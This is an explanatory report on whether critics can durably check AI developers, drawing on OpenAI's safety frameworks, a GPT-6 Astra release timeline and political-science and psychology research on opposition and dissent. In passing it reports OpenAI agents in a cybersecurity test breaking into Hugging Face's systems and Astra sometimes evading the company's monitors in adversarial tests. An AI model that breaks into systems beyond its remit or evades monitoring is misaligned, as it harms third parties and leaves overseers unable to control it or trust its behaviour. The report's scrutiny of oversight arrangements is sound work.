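# Whether internal or external critics can serve as a durable check on AI developers

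## What a durable check on an AI developer would be

A handful of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable AI models. Each largely decides for itself what to train next, what its staff may use a model for, and when to release it to customers. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require these companies to publish and report certain information, but mostly leave those decisions to them.

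In this report, a critic is a person or body that disputes a developer's decisions on safety or ethical grounds, whether or not the developer employs them. A check is an arrangement through which critics can change, delay or stop decisions by the developer's leaders. A developer that employs hundreds of critics still has no check if its leaders are free to overrule every objection.

### The rules a developer writes for itself

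Much of the argument over a model is about the developer's safety framework, its published rules on which safeguards must exist before it trains or deploys a more capable model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research), and sets two thresholds for each. A model at "High" would make an existing route to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model without sufficient safeguards. A model at "Critical" would open a new route, and the safeguards must exist during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

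OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives critics a standard to hold the company to, but the company can rewrite it. Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company called a "voluntary framework" when announcing the third version (Anthropic, 2026). Its page of policy updates lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The law now requires some of the content. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices meet Californian and European requirements. The Preparedness Framework also includes practices that the law does not require, as OpenAI noted, and the company can drop those when it chooses.

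### One model, from training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's dated accounts of the preceding weeks let readers follow the model through each stage.

The decision to train belongs to management. Employees can argue against a training run or refuse to work on it, but an outsider will rarely know that it exists. Training can stop, though. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, after OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not one of the models involved. OpenAI held back a larger run, meant for future versions of Astra, until 28 August. It attributes both delays to the incident and its own security requirements. Staff may well have pressed for the delays in private, but an outsider can't tell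 from the published account.

During internal testing, automated tests produce a report on the model's capabilities for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or his designee decides. A group member who doubts the results can press for deeper tests. An ordinary employee can ask for a summary of the results and report a suspected breach of the framework. For Astra, this stage became public on 7 August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and said it would bring in government agencies and "select AI safety organizations", chosen by OpenAI, as testers.

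OpenAI's 2025 framework does not specify what safeguards a Critical model needs. It commits OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified them, and OpenAI said then that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was still rewriting it. On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. That judgement may have been right, but outside critics could not check it against the 2025 framework.

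The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff and systems start to use the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", a test of the model's behaviour that can keep it from staff. Whoever runs that test has real power over the decision, provided that nobody above them can approve the model regardless. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that research systems can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That is quick enough, and a critic would find it harder to get someone to give the instruction.

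The chief executive or his designate again decides on release, though the board may reverse the decision. Customers, independent researchers and most journalists can examine the model only once it is released. Astra was released 27 days after the first public warning and two days after the Critical designation. OpenAI's overview, published on release day, reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors in adversarial tests. Many critics would have wanted this finding earlier. OpenAI also reported that Astra broke safety restrictions less often. By the time outsiders could dispute how the company had weighed these two results, it had already decided to release the model.

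### Why use inside the company matters

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how internal systems may differ from public ones. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal model may be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which customers' chatbots cannot do.

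A released model also produces evidence whether or not its developer wants it to. Users complain, researchers probe it, reporters write about it and competitors run comparisons. A model in internal use produces none of this, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. The model may also be helping to build the next one, so critics who wait for its release may be arguing about a model that has already shaped its successor. Kwon and Casper cite a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code.

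When a company keeps a model internal, misuse by a malicious stranger is not the main threat, because the company controls the environment and knows its users. But this does little to reduce the danger that the model itself acts outside its instructions, which OpenAI treats as a risk both inside and outside the company. When staff at OpenAI and Anthropic voiced alarm about unreleased models in November 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

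The evidence on internal safeguards is also mixed. Stix and colleagues conceded that their comparison of internal and external safeguards was speculative because outsiders could see so little. OpenAI's test before internal use and its monitoring of Astra address part of their complaint, but the account of both comes from OpenAI itself.

The law covers internal use unevenly. Kwon and Casper (January 2026) found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly address internal use but leave key trigger words such as "extensively" undefined and provide no independent way to verify what a company reports. A proposed federal bill would have applied only after a company released the system externally. They read several provisions of the European Union's AI Act as covering internal use, whereas *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open. In *What Should Frontier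 AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report on an internal model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, with some information made public and some given privately to regulators. This would help critics know what is going on but would not by itself enable them to stop it.

### To inform, to delay, to forbid

Critics can have three powers over a company's decision, and people often confuse them when arguing about oversight. Critics can inform, by finding something out and telling the decision-makers or the public. They can delay, by making the company wait, for instance until a test is complete. They can forbid the decision if they hold a formal veto.

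OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the first of these and only a weak version of the second. It can ask for more evidence, but the framework lets the company's leaders decide without it, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board can forbid, because it may reverse a decision. In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees, gained the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. This gives the trust a say over information, which can matter a great deal but does not by itself let the trust hold back a model.

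Other powers besides the veto are worth having. One is access to timely information, because a director who learns of an internal deployment six months late can no longer veto it. The power to delay can also be worth more than it looks, and leaders resist it, because a few weeks can decide whether a plan still makes commercial sense when a rival may release next month.

The people who might hold these powers differ a good deal:

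- Directors sit on the company's board and can overrule its chief executive.
- Safety staff run the tests and write the reports that a release decision draws on.
- Ordinary employees seldom have a formal say, but the company cannot build models without their work.
- Hired evaluators are outside specialists who test models at the developer's invitation, and some, known as embedded evaluators, work within the company with access to its systems, records or staff.
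- Campaigners try to raise the political and commercial price of a decision.
- Journalists publish what a company would rather keep private.
- Courts can order a company to stop, though only when someone brings a case and the law supports it.

On this list, only directors and courts can normally forbid anything. Everyone else has to persuade them or the chief executive, or make the developer lose too much by going ahead.

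### What "durable" means

A check is durable if it still works after a change of leaders, a conflict that costs the company money, and a change in the disputed issue. A check can pass one of these tests and fail another.

Whether a check survives a change of leaders depends largely on who appoints the critics and who can remove them. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, and members serve one-year terms. OpenAI reasonably defends the turnover as a source of fresh perspectives, but it also means that a new chief executive could have an entirely new group within a year without breaking any rule.

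It is harder to judge in advance whether a check will hold when a conflict costs money, because a check that has never cost anyone much is untested in that respect. One clue is that the framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, that OpenAI admits the change publicly, and that it stays more protective than the rival. This is a sensible provision in one respect, since holding back alone achieves less once a rival has already created the danger. But it also means OpenAI can loosen its requirements just when competition makes them most expensive to keep.

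A check can fail when the issue changes, whether it depends on rules or on people. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers and left it to other policies, so a critic worried about political manipulation cannot use the procedure available to a critic worried about cyber risk. Critics may also divide over a new issue. Political scientists distinguish a structural opposition, which stays together across issues, from an issue-specific one, which forms over a single decision and may dissolve by the next.

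Critics can win on the merits and still meet none of these conditions. In an invented case, four safety researchers at a company called Larkfield discover that its new model provides dangerous information about pathogens after an hour of coaxing. They take the result to the company's advisory panel, a director backs them, and the chief executive postpones the release for eight weeks while engineers fix the problem.

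In the spring the chief executive leaves. When the terms of the panel's two most stubborn members end, her successor replaces them with two product managers. In the summer the researchers find a similar fault in the next model, but a rival has just released its own model, and a customer will cancel a $300 million contract if Larkfield misses its release date. The panel still recommends a delay. The new chief executive reads the recommendation and releases the model on time, with a warning in the documentation. By autumn the dispute is over whether the model should run Larkfield's research overnight, unsupervised. Two of the four researchers object, the other two are in favour because it would double the output of their safety work, and the panel makes no recommendation. Nobody at Larkfield has broken a rule. The critics had power in the first year only because the chief executive at the time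 was willing to listen.

### Two places to start from

Some people hope critics can check AI developers because of what critics know. Regulators cannot independently find out which models a company uses internally or what those models can do, as Kwon and Casper point out. The staff who build and test the models can, and some of them strongly want to object. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, says that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but privately express the same fears he does. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with him. On this view, only the developer's own critics, and perhaps the evaluators it lets in, have both the knowledge and the motive to object. Campaigners have the motive but lack the knowledge, and rival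 companies have much of the knowledge but gain from objecting only when it hurts a competitor.

The opposing view starts from these same critics' dependence on the company. The company pays the staff, its leaders appoint the advisers, and the evaluators can test only what it lets them see. They may therefore stay silent or succumb to capture, in which critics come to serve the interests of the body they are meant to check. Coxon made his statement after resigning, but Hubinger made his while still employed, which counts against the claim that dependence silences everyone. Both, however, were using the power to inform, and a company can tolerate a good deal of that without changing its release dates.

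These views conflict less than they seem to, because critics may well be both the best-informed people available and badly placed to insist on changes. The disagreement is over whether anyone can be that well informed without depending on the developer. Nuclear power suggests that this is at least possible. Kwon and Casper note that the US regulator keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. These inspectors can still come to side with the operator if they spend long enough among its staff, but they don't need its permission to inspect.

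## Decide what kind of opposition the critics form

Critics of AI developers seldom have a position as fixed as that of a nuclear plant inspector, who has the same employer and the same rights in every dispute, large or small. Researchers may unite against the release of one model and disagree about the next. Some will accept whatever the chief executive decides as long as he hears them out, while others think no company should be making such decisions at all. Anyone who plans to rely on critics has to know which kind they are relying on. Political scientists have asked much the same question about parties since the 1950s, and much of what they found applies to companies too.

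### One lasting group, or a new coalition each time

In *Political Oppositions in Western Democracies* (1966), the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that "a distinctive, persistent, unified structural opposition scarcely exists in the United States". He argued that nobody could point to "the" opposition there, because the coalition that opposes the government on one matter may break up over another, or may even govern. For example, a senator can oppose the president on tariffs and support him on the budget a few months later.

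Jones (1968), in *The Minority Party and Policy-Making in the House of Representatives*, agreed that American opposition was not one cohesive group, but replied that Congress had usually had an identifiable minority party. This party did not always oppose the majority, but it persisted. Despite repeated election defeats, a sizeable number of congressmen, senators and candidates still called themselves Republicans and organised as such in Congress. Jones drew on cases from the presidencies of Woodrow Wilson and Franklin Roosevelt and from the 1950s and 1960s.

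One of his cases supports Dahl as much as it supports him. Wilson wanted to repeal an exemption that favoured American coastal shipping in the Panama Canal. The Speaker and the majority leader, both from Wilson's own party, opposed him, so he built a majority without them that included some Republicans. The opposition on that vote did not follow party lines, but the Republicans remained a party, ready to oppose Wilson on the next bill.

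Dahl asked who sides with whom on each decision, while Jones asked whether an organisation survives from one decision to the next. Critics don't have to be unanimous to check an AI developer, but they can hardly do it without an organisation, because someone has to remember what the company promised last year and know whom to call when it breaks the promise.

American politics has also changed since they wrote. Helms (2022), in *Political Oppositions in Democratic and Authoritarian Regimes*, describes polarisation in Congress as so well established that scholars now look for whatever cooperation between the parties remains. Parties in a parliamentary system have a strong reason to stay united, because a majority of members can remove the government at any time. A presidential system has no such incentive, but American legislators became more cohesive anyway because the conflict between the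 parties sharpened. Similarly, if repeated disputes divide an AI company's staff along the same line, a loose coalition of critics may become a standing one without anyone planning it.

### Dahl's six dimensions

Dahl compared oppositions on six dimensions, which Garritzmann (2017), in *How Much Power Do Oppositions Have?*, sets out as follows:

- Cohesion: how many groups make up the opposition, and how well each of them holds together.
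- Competitiveness: how far a gain for one side in elections or in parliament is a loss for the other.
- Setting: where the two sides meet, for instance in parliament, at elections or in the street.
- Distinctiveness: how easily an observer can tell the opposition from the government.
- Goals: what the opposition wants to change.
- Strategies: how it goes about changing it.

Several of these look odd when the critics work for the company. Distinctiveness is low because the people who object to a model have often helped to build it, and the executives they oppose may share their fears, as Jacob Coxon said of Anthropic's executives. Competitiveness is also low because a safety team's budget may grow with the company's revenue, in which case both sides gain from a successful release. A critic in that position can still object, but has more to lose from winning than a member of a rival party would.

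Dahl doubted that any scheme could neatly classify the patterns he found. Garritzmann adds that the six dimensions mix causes with effects, because a group's strategy partly determines how distinct it looks. Someone judging a group of AI critics can start with cohesion and goals, then use the other four dimensions to add detail.

### What the critics object to

According to Mair's *Political Opposition and the European Union* (2007), Dahl's classification by goals separates opposition to a government's policies, to its personnel, and to the polity, meaning the whole system of government. Mair matches these goals with three forms of opposition that Otto Kirchheimer, a German-born political scientist, described in 1957.

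Kirchheimer called the British pattern "classical opposition", though it is better known as loyal opposition. Those out of power attack the government's policies and offer alternatives, but recognise its right to govern. A researcher who thinks a model needs two more months of testing, but accepts that the chief executive will decide, is this kind of critic. An opposition of principle rejects the system itself, as would a critic who believes that no private company should decide whether to build such a model. In the third form, which Kirchheimer called the elimination of opposition, rivals compete for posts without any real difference over policy. This would happen at an AI company if its critics wanted a new head of safety who would approve exactly the same releases.

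The size of a critic's demand does not determine what kind of opposition the critic forms. Mair notes that a voter who rejects the European Union is an anti-system opponent, whereas a voter who only wants it to gain no further powers is defending the status quo. Similarly, an employee who wants a developer to stop at its present model is making an enormous demand, but is still a loyal opponent if they accept how the company makes decisions. Another employee may ask for only one test result and yet regard the whole enterprise as illegitimate.

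The political scientist Giovanni Sartori distinguished real opposition from anti-system opposition, which undermines the legitimacy of the regime it opposes. Helms describes an older view that a party was genuine opposition only if the other parties thought it able and willing to take its turn in government, a test no AI critic would pass. But Helms counts every party outside the government as opposition, including anti-system parties, partly because those parties have changed so much in practice.

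Nathalie Brack and Sharon Weinblum objected in 2011 that the traditional categories of opposition concentrate on parties in parliament and build in a judgement about which opponents are acceptable. Garritzmann similarly argues that sorting opponents into loyal, semi-loyal and disloyal is normative rather than analytical. This matters inside a company, because the executives being criticised are the most likely to call a critic disloyal. The label is still useful if it is based on what critics say they would accept, rather than on how annoying they are.

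The way those in power treat critics can also change what kind of opponents they become. Dahl argued in *Regimes and Oppositions* (1973) that a government which treats all opposition as dangerous makes enemies of people who would have been loyal had it tolerated them. Their disloyalty then seems to justify the government's suspicion. Mair similarly argues that people in a system with no room for classical opposition either submit or turn against the system altogether, as in Northern Ireland in the 1950s and 1960s. He says that citizens of the European Union can vote and have representatives but cannot organise an opposition that campaigns to replace a government, so those who dislike EU policies end up opposing the Union itself.

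Mair's main evidence is suggestive at best. In 2005 French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed European constitution, with 45% in favour in France and fewer than 40% in the Netherlands. He concedes that many were also worried about EU enlargement and prices under the euro, neither of which was on the ballot. The system was also not entirely closed, since the European Parliament had forced a nominee to the European Commission to withdraw in 2004.

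Employees can also leave a company much more easily than Mair's citizens can leave their country. Coxon resigned from Anthropic and spoke out, rather than submitting or trying to overthrow the company from within. An executive who closes off internal objections should expect some employees to stay silent, some to campaign and some to leave, and may mistake the departures for renewed agreement.

### What a parliament gives its opposition

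A loyal opposition needs resources as well as courtesy, and parliaments provide money, staff, information and time. Since 1975, the British state has helped fund opposition parties' parliamentary work through a scheme known as Short money. This lets a party employ researchers without needing the government to approve their research.

Garritzmann measured many of the other resources in 21 parliamentary democracies, using data from the late 1980s and the 1990s. He separated an opposition's job of controlling the government, which includes monitoring and shaping what the government does, from the job of presenting alternatives to the public. He scored five institutions from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores into an overall index.

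Committees are the best place for an opposition to exert control. The formula for their score is:

Committee score = √(strength of the committees × the opposition's opportunities within them)

Strength depends on the number and size of the committees, whether they match the ministries, and how many staff they have per member. Opportunities depend on whether the opposition gets a proportional share of the chairs and may publish a minority report, whether meetings are closed to the public, and what information the committee can demand. The formula takes the square root of the product of the two, so the score is zero if either is zero, and a powerful committee does little for an opposition that has few rights in it. With 0.8 for strength and 0.2 for opportunities, the score is 0.4, where a simple average would give 0.5.

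Garritzmann counts closed meetings in an opposition's favour because parties can bargain more freely in private. But a party that helped to write a law cannot credibly attack it later. Safety staff who negotiate changes to a model before release have the same difficulty. If they get half of what they asked for, they will find it awkward to tell a reporter that releasing the model is reckless.

The usefulness of a right to information depends heavily on the deadline for answering. Germany, Sweden, Britain and three other countries required the government to answer a written question within a week, and received full marks. Austria and the Netherlands allowed 42 days or more and scored zero, as did Portugal, which had no deadline. Under the Dutch deadline, a critic could have questioned OpenAI on the day of its first public warning about GPT-6 Astra and received the answer after the release.

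Garritzmann scores the opposition's influence on the agenda by asking whether it has a say in what parliament discusses, whether it may propose bills that involve spending, and whether the government can cut short its delaying tactics, a power known in Britain as the guillotine. OpenAI has a similar rule that its Safety Advisory Group cannot "filibuster" a decision. The two remaining scores cover oral questions, which he treats as a means of control, and the regular question time in which opposition leaders confront the government, often on television.

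The table gives his results for eight countries.

| Country | Control | Presenting alternatives | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Norway | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Germany | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Austria | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| United Kingdom | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Netherlands | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Spain | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| France | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Britain and the Netherlands have almost the same overall score for opposite reasons. The British opposition can make itself heard everywhere but can stop very little, while the Dutch one can shape policy but has few chances to show the public what it would do differently. Sweden and Norway score highly on both voice and control, so an opposition can have one without giving up the other. A company that boasts of "strong internal challenge" might mean that its critics can speak up or that they can influence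 decisions.

The figures are decades old, and Garritzmann warns against reading much into exact differences between countries. They also measure rights, not behaviour. He cites a study of the Bavarian parliament in which the Social Democrats cooperated with the government while the Greens confronted it, although both parties worked under the same rules. An AI developer could likewise give two safety teams the same powers and find that one negotiates with it while the other confronts it.

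His index leaves out powers beyond ordinary parliamentary business, including some that matter most to a minority. Article 44 of Germany's constitution obliges the lower house to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one. In France, since 1974, sixty members of either chamber have been able to send a new law to the Constitutional Council, which can strike it down before it takes effect. Opposition parties brought 96.2% of the cases that came from parliament up to 2000, according to Helms's earlier article, *Five Ways of Institutionalizing Political Opposition* (2004). The French opposition has the lowest overall score of the 21 countries, but it can have laws reviewed by a body the government doesn't control.

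That article distinguishes five models of opposition, using one country as the case for each. Britain relies on an official opposition in parliament. In Germany, the opposition can also go to the constitutional court, and it may have allies in the state governments, which share power over federal laws. French opponents can turn to the Constitutional Council, and at times they have held the prime minister's office while a rival held the presidency. In the United States, the president's opponents may control Congress, which can investigate or impeach him. In Switzerland, the main parties govern together and leave much of the opposing to voters, who can reject laws in referendums.

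Helms finds that no model of opposition is best in general. But the British model is the easiest for a developer to imitate and gives its critics the least control. A company can let anyone question the chief executive at a monthly meeting and still release whatever it likes.

### How to classify a group of AI critics

These distinctions reduce to four steps, which an outsider can mostly carry out from public records and a few interviews.

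1. List the group's last three or four disputes with the company and note who objected in each. If the same people keep appearing, and meet between disputes, the opposition is structural. If the names change, it is issue-specific. A single dispute can't settle this.
2. Ask members whether they would accept a decision against them if the company followed its own procedure. Those who would are a loyal opposition. Those who deny the company's right to decide are an opposition of principle. Don't take the executives' word for it.
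3. Write down what the group has that the company's leaders cannot withdraw. This could be a budget, staff of its own, access to documents, a fixed place on the board's agenda, or the right to start an outside inquiry.
4. Find out whether the group works in private, in public or both, because that affects what it can shape and what it can credibly attack.

Three groups come out quite differently:

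- OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a standing, loyal body that works in private and has almost nothing that the company's leaders cannot take back.
- The OpenAI and Anthropic staff who voiced alarm about unreleased models in November 2026 are an issue coalition until a later dispute shows that they stay together, and a loyal one if they would accept their executives' decision.
- PauseAI, which campaigns for governments to halt the training of the most powerful models, is a standing opposition of principle that works in public, independent of the developers but without access to their systems.

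A group can be hard to classify because its members disagree. That disagreement is worth recording because executives will probably notice it too, and a promise to consult the group may satisfy its loyal members and leave the rest on their own.

### Where the comparison with parliament fails

A parliamentary opposition exists because the government can lose office. A party that may have to run the hospitals next year is careful about what it promises, and a government that may soon be in opposition has a reason to leave its opponents some rights. A company's board can dismiss the chief executive, but the critics on staff will not take over, so executives lack that reason to protect them. Safety researchers may well be as careful as an opposition party, but not because they might have to run the company.

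Without elections, the British arrangement loses most of its force. British opposition leaders can do little except speak, and their words matter because voters hear them and can then remove the government. AI critics with an open letter and an interested reporter can speak to the public in roughly the same way, but they have no electorate to act on what they say. Customers, investors, job applicants and legislators can partly take the voters' place, but they don't have to choose on a fixed day, and most will be focused on other things.

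Another difference is that a developer may lose customers to a rival with weaker safeguards if it delays a model, whereas a minister who delays a bill for three months does not usually lose it to a competing government. Even a sympathetic executive will weigh the risk of losing customers against the critics' request, and an opposition that ignores that risk will sound naive to the people it has to persuade.

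Powers of control carry over from parliaments to companies better than powers of publicity do. A right to see test results within a week would be as useful to a critic in a company as to a member of parliament, but it also has to be hard to revoke. Amending the German constitution takes two thirds of both chambers, so a governing party with a bare majority cannot abolish the minority's right to an inquiry. A company can usually change an internal policy whenever its leaders agree to. To give critics comparable protection, it would have to put the right in a contract, in its corporate charter, or under the supervision of a regulator.

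Critics can have power even if they cannot form a party. *Control without Opposition* describes the common belief that an organised party opposition is both necessary and sufficient for the governed to control their government. Switzerland casts doubt on whether it is necessary, since voters there can overturn laws even though the main parties govern together. Courts and safety inspectors also restrain people without competing for their jobs. An AI developer's critics may therefore do better to act like inspectors than like an opposition party seeking office.

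### Large coalitions and small minorities

Dahl, in *Reflections on Opposition in Western Democracies* (1965), asked how much opposition is desirable and of what kind, and held that answering requires several criteria. For a check on AI developers, two of the most important are how many people the critics can bring to one dispute and how many will still be there for the next, and these two criteria conflict.

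Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers oppose releasing a nearly finished model that can help with pathogens, 250 oppose a proposed surveillance contract, and 200 oppose letting the model run research without supervision. Only 40 oppose all three. The chief executive could move those 40 to other projects, or wait for them to resign, and the company would carry on. She could not do that to 300 researchers without damaging her own plans, which is why a coalition over a single issue can be effective. But 260 of the 300 would stay out of at least one of the other two disputes, so she may only need to wait for the coalition to break up.

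The smaller group is also more predictable. Helms notes that opposition politicians in the British system may feel bound to attack proposals they think deserve support, and so lose credibility. Forty employees who object to everything have the same problem, even if they are right every time. Executives can prepare a reply in advance, and colleagues begin to think each objection reflects the objectors more than the decision. A group can protect its credibility by publicly endorsing the releases it supports, because its objection to a later one will then be harder to dismiss.

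The opposite danger is that critics become too cooperative the longer they serve. A German study that Helms reviews found that the longer an opposition party had sat in parliament, the more likely it was to cooperate with the government rather than confront it, other things being equal. Experienced members may have learned what is achievable, or they may have been captured. Cooperation is consistent with both, so an observer has to look at whether a group of critics still objects when its objection would hurt the company's interests.

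More influence also might not make critics stronger as a group. Ko Maeda, whose research Helms also reviews, studied 18 parliamentary democracies and found that oppositions were more fragmented where parliamentary rules gave them more say over policy. Oppositions without influence tended to consolidate to compete better. Critics at a company probably wouldn't consolidate for that reason, because they have no election to win. But influence might still divide them, because members of a safety team with a say in decisions have something to disagree about, such as whether to accept a compromise.

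Fragmentation has mixed effects. Helms cites a study of ten Central and East European democracies that linked divided oppositions to weaker political competition, and possibly to less public support for democracy. A survey experiment in Spain, however, concluded that division can improve accountability. For AI critics, the effect depends a good deal on whether they must take a joint position. A regulator may learn more from five independent evaluators who disagree in public than from a joint statement, but a divided group of employees who must agree on one recommendation may produce nothing.

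The most promising arrangement resembles the one Jones found in Congress, where a small organisation persists and a different coalition forms around it in each dispute. The organisation could have just a few staff on secure contracts, a multi-year budget, an archive of the company's commitments, and the right to call in an outside reviewer. Its supporters would not all need to share one view of AI. If Larkfield's advisory panel had allowed minority reports, as many parliamentary committees do, the two researchers who objected to unsupervised work could still have given the board their reasons.

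## Test whether dissent changes the group's decisions

A minority report gives the board the critics' reasons, but the board can read them and still make the same decision. Most critics of AI developers have no veto, so they have to persuade someone who does. Psychologists have measured since the 1960s how often a minority persuades others by argument, and former officials have described what happened to people who tried it in government.

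### The blue slides

In 1969 the social psychologist Serge Moscovici and two colleagues reversed the usual experiment on conformity, in which one person faces a unanimous group. They put four students in a room with two actors, checked that everyone had normal colour vision, and showed them 36 blue slides that differed only in brightness. Everyone named the colour aloud. In some groups the actors called every slide green, and in others they called 24 green and 12 blue. A control group answered privately, without actors.

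Moscovici and a colleague repeated the experiment in 1976 and added groups in which four actors faced two students. *Minority influence* (Butera, Falomir Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of both experiments.

| Students heard | "Green" answers, 1969 | "Green" answers, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| A consistent minority | 8.42% | 10.07% |
| An inconsistent minority | 1.25% | 0.75% |
| A consistent majority | not tested | 40.16% |
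| An inconsistent majority | not tested | 12.07% |
| Nobody (control) | 0.25% | 1.22% |

Four students naming the color of 36 slides give 144 answers. In an average group, a consistent pair got the students to answer "green" about twelve times, and an inconsistent pair fewer than two. Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* reports that about a third of the participants said green at least once. The effect is real but small, and a consistent majority had about four times as much influence.

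Afterwards, each student took a private test with discs that ranged from blue to green. Those who had heard the consistent minority began calling the discs green at a bluer shade, and this shift was most likely among students who had never said "green" aloud. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Minority Influence and Conversion Behavior in a Perceptual Task*, explained that people at first assume a minority is wrong. If it persists, they reconsider its view, but they avoid agreeing in public because they would then be deviants too.

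Moscovici and Personnaz tried to show that a minority could change even what people saw, but admitted that their result was more suggestive than firmly established. Butera and colleagues recount that other researchers repeated the study and found the same shift whether the actor spoke for a minority or a majority. Those researchers suggested that any strange answer makes people look harder at the slide.

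The broader pattern has held up better. *Minority Influence* (Wood et al., 1994) reviewed 97 experiments and found that minorities had the most influence on people's private answers to questions only indirectly related to what the minority had argued for. They had less influence on public answers and on private answers to the question itself. In one later study, students considered a minority's proposal for a final exam on the whole course. Those who had to write down both good and bad consequences did not become more supportive of the exam, but they did become more supportive of other ways to make the course harder.

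This is discouraging for a critic who wants to stop a release, because an executive who approves it is answering the critic's question directly, and colleagues will see the answer. The executive might privately come to agree with the critic and order better tests for the next model, but still release this one.

A minority has a better chance of swaying a group that has to reach a joint decision. Prislin (2022), in *Minority Influence*, notes that members of such groups have often changed their public position on the issue the minority raised. She still concludes that minorities rarely prevail, and that when they do, it is mostly by making the majority doubt its own view. A safety panel that must discuss a release until it agrees on a recommendation therefore gives critics a better chance of influence than a meeting where they speak and someone else decides.

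### How the minority argues

Wood and colleagues found that minorities were especially influential when others saw them as consistent. Repeating the same answer is not enough to create that impression. In a 1974 version of the slide experiment, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues had the actors call the bright slides green and the dim ones green-blue, or the reverse. Participants answered green more often than when the actors said green every time, because the actors' varied answers seemed to depend on the slides. Similarly, critics who endorse some releases and oppose others can seem consistent if they apply the same test to every model.

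Refusing to compromise can backfire. In a mock jury that Nemeth ran in 1986, one actor argued for low compensation for the victim of a ski-lift accident. The others ignored the argument when the actor refused to change the figure, but when the actor offered a figure closer to theirs, they moved towards the actor's position too. The psychologist Gabriel Mugny argued that a minority should stand firm against the people in power but be flexible with the population they govern. In a company, that would mean maintaining an objection in front of the chief executive while negotiating with the engineers over how to meet it.

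Minorities also lose influence when the majority can easily dismiss them. In one of Mugny's experiments, participants who heard that the task involved optical illusions ignored the minority, presumably because they assumed it had made a mistake. Executives can dismiss a safety concern in the same way by calling it a technical misunderstanding. Listeners also discount people who seem to be arguing for their own interests. According to Simply Psychology, in a 1982 study, gay speakers arguing for gay rights influenced a straight audience less than straight speakers did. A product engineer who asks for a delay may therefore persuade more colleagues than a safety researcher whose team would grow because of the delay.

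### Appointing someone to object

A minority that persuades nobody can still improve a decision. Nemeth and a colleague asked people to find a simple figure hidden in more complicated ones, after hearing the answers of either a minority of two actors or a majority of four. People who heard the minority found more correct figures that nobody had pointed out, whether or not the minority was right. People who heard the majority were more likely to copy its answers.

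Appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose job in the meeting is to argue against the plan, may not fully provide this benefit. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that a genuine dissenter stimulated more and better ideas than any of three versions of the role. In one version, the group didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought. In another, it knew that the person disagreed with the case they were making, and in the last it knew that they believed it.

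A companion experiment, quoted in *Is “Devil’s Advocate” a bad way to improve decision making?*, compared genuine dissent with a devil's advocate and with no dissent. Genuine dissent led people to think more originally, consider the opposite position more, and change their minds more. The devil's advocate led them to think of more reasons for what they already believed. A company that stages a debate before each release may therefore make its executives more confident without giving them any new information.

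These results are a problem for staff whose job is to object. Most members of a safety team presumably believe what they say, but one of Nemeth's devil's advocates also believed what they argued, and that didn't help enough. Once colleagues can attribute an objection to the objector's job, they have less reason to ask whether it is true. The job can also be unpleasant. Popular Science's *Does playing devil’s advocate do more harm than good?* describes a 2014 study in which people assigned to give others negative feedback felt their own place in the group was threatened.

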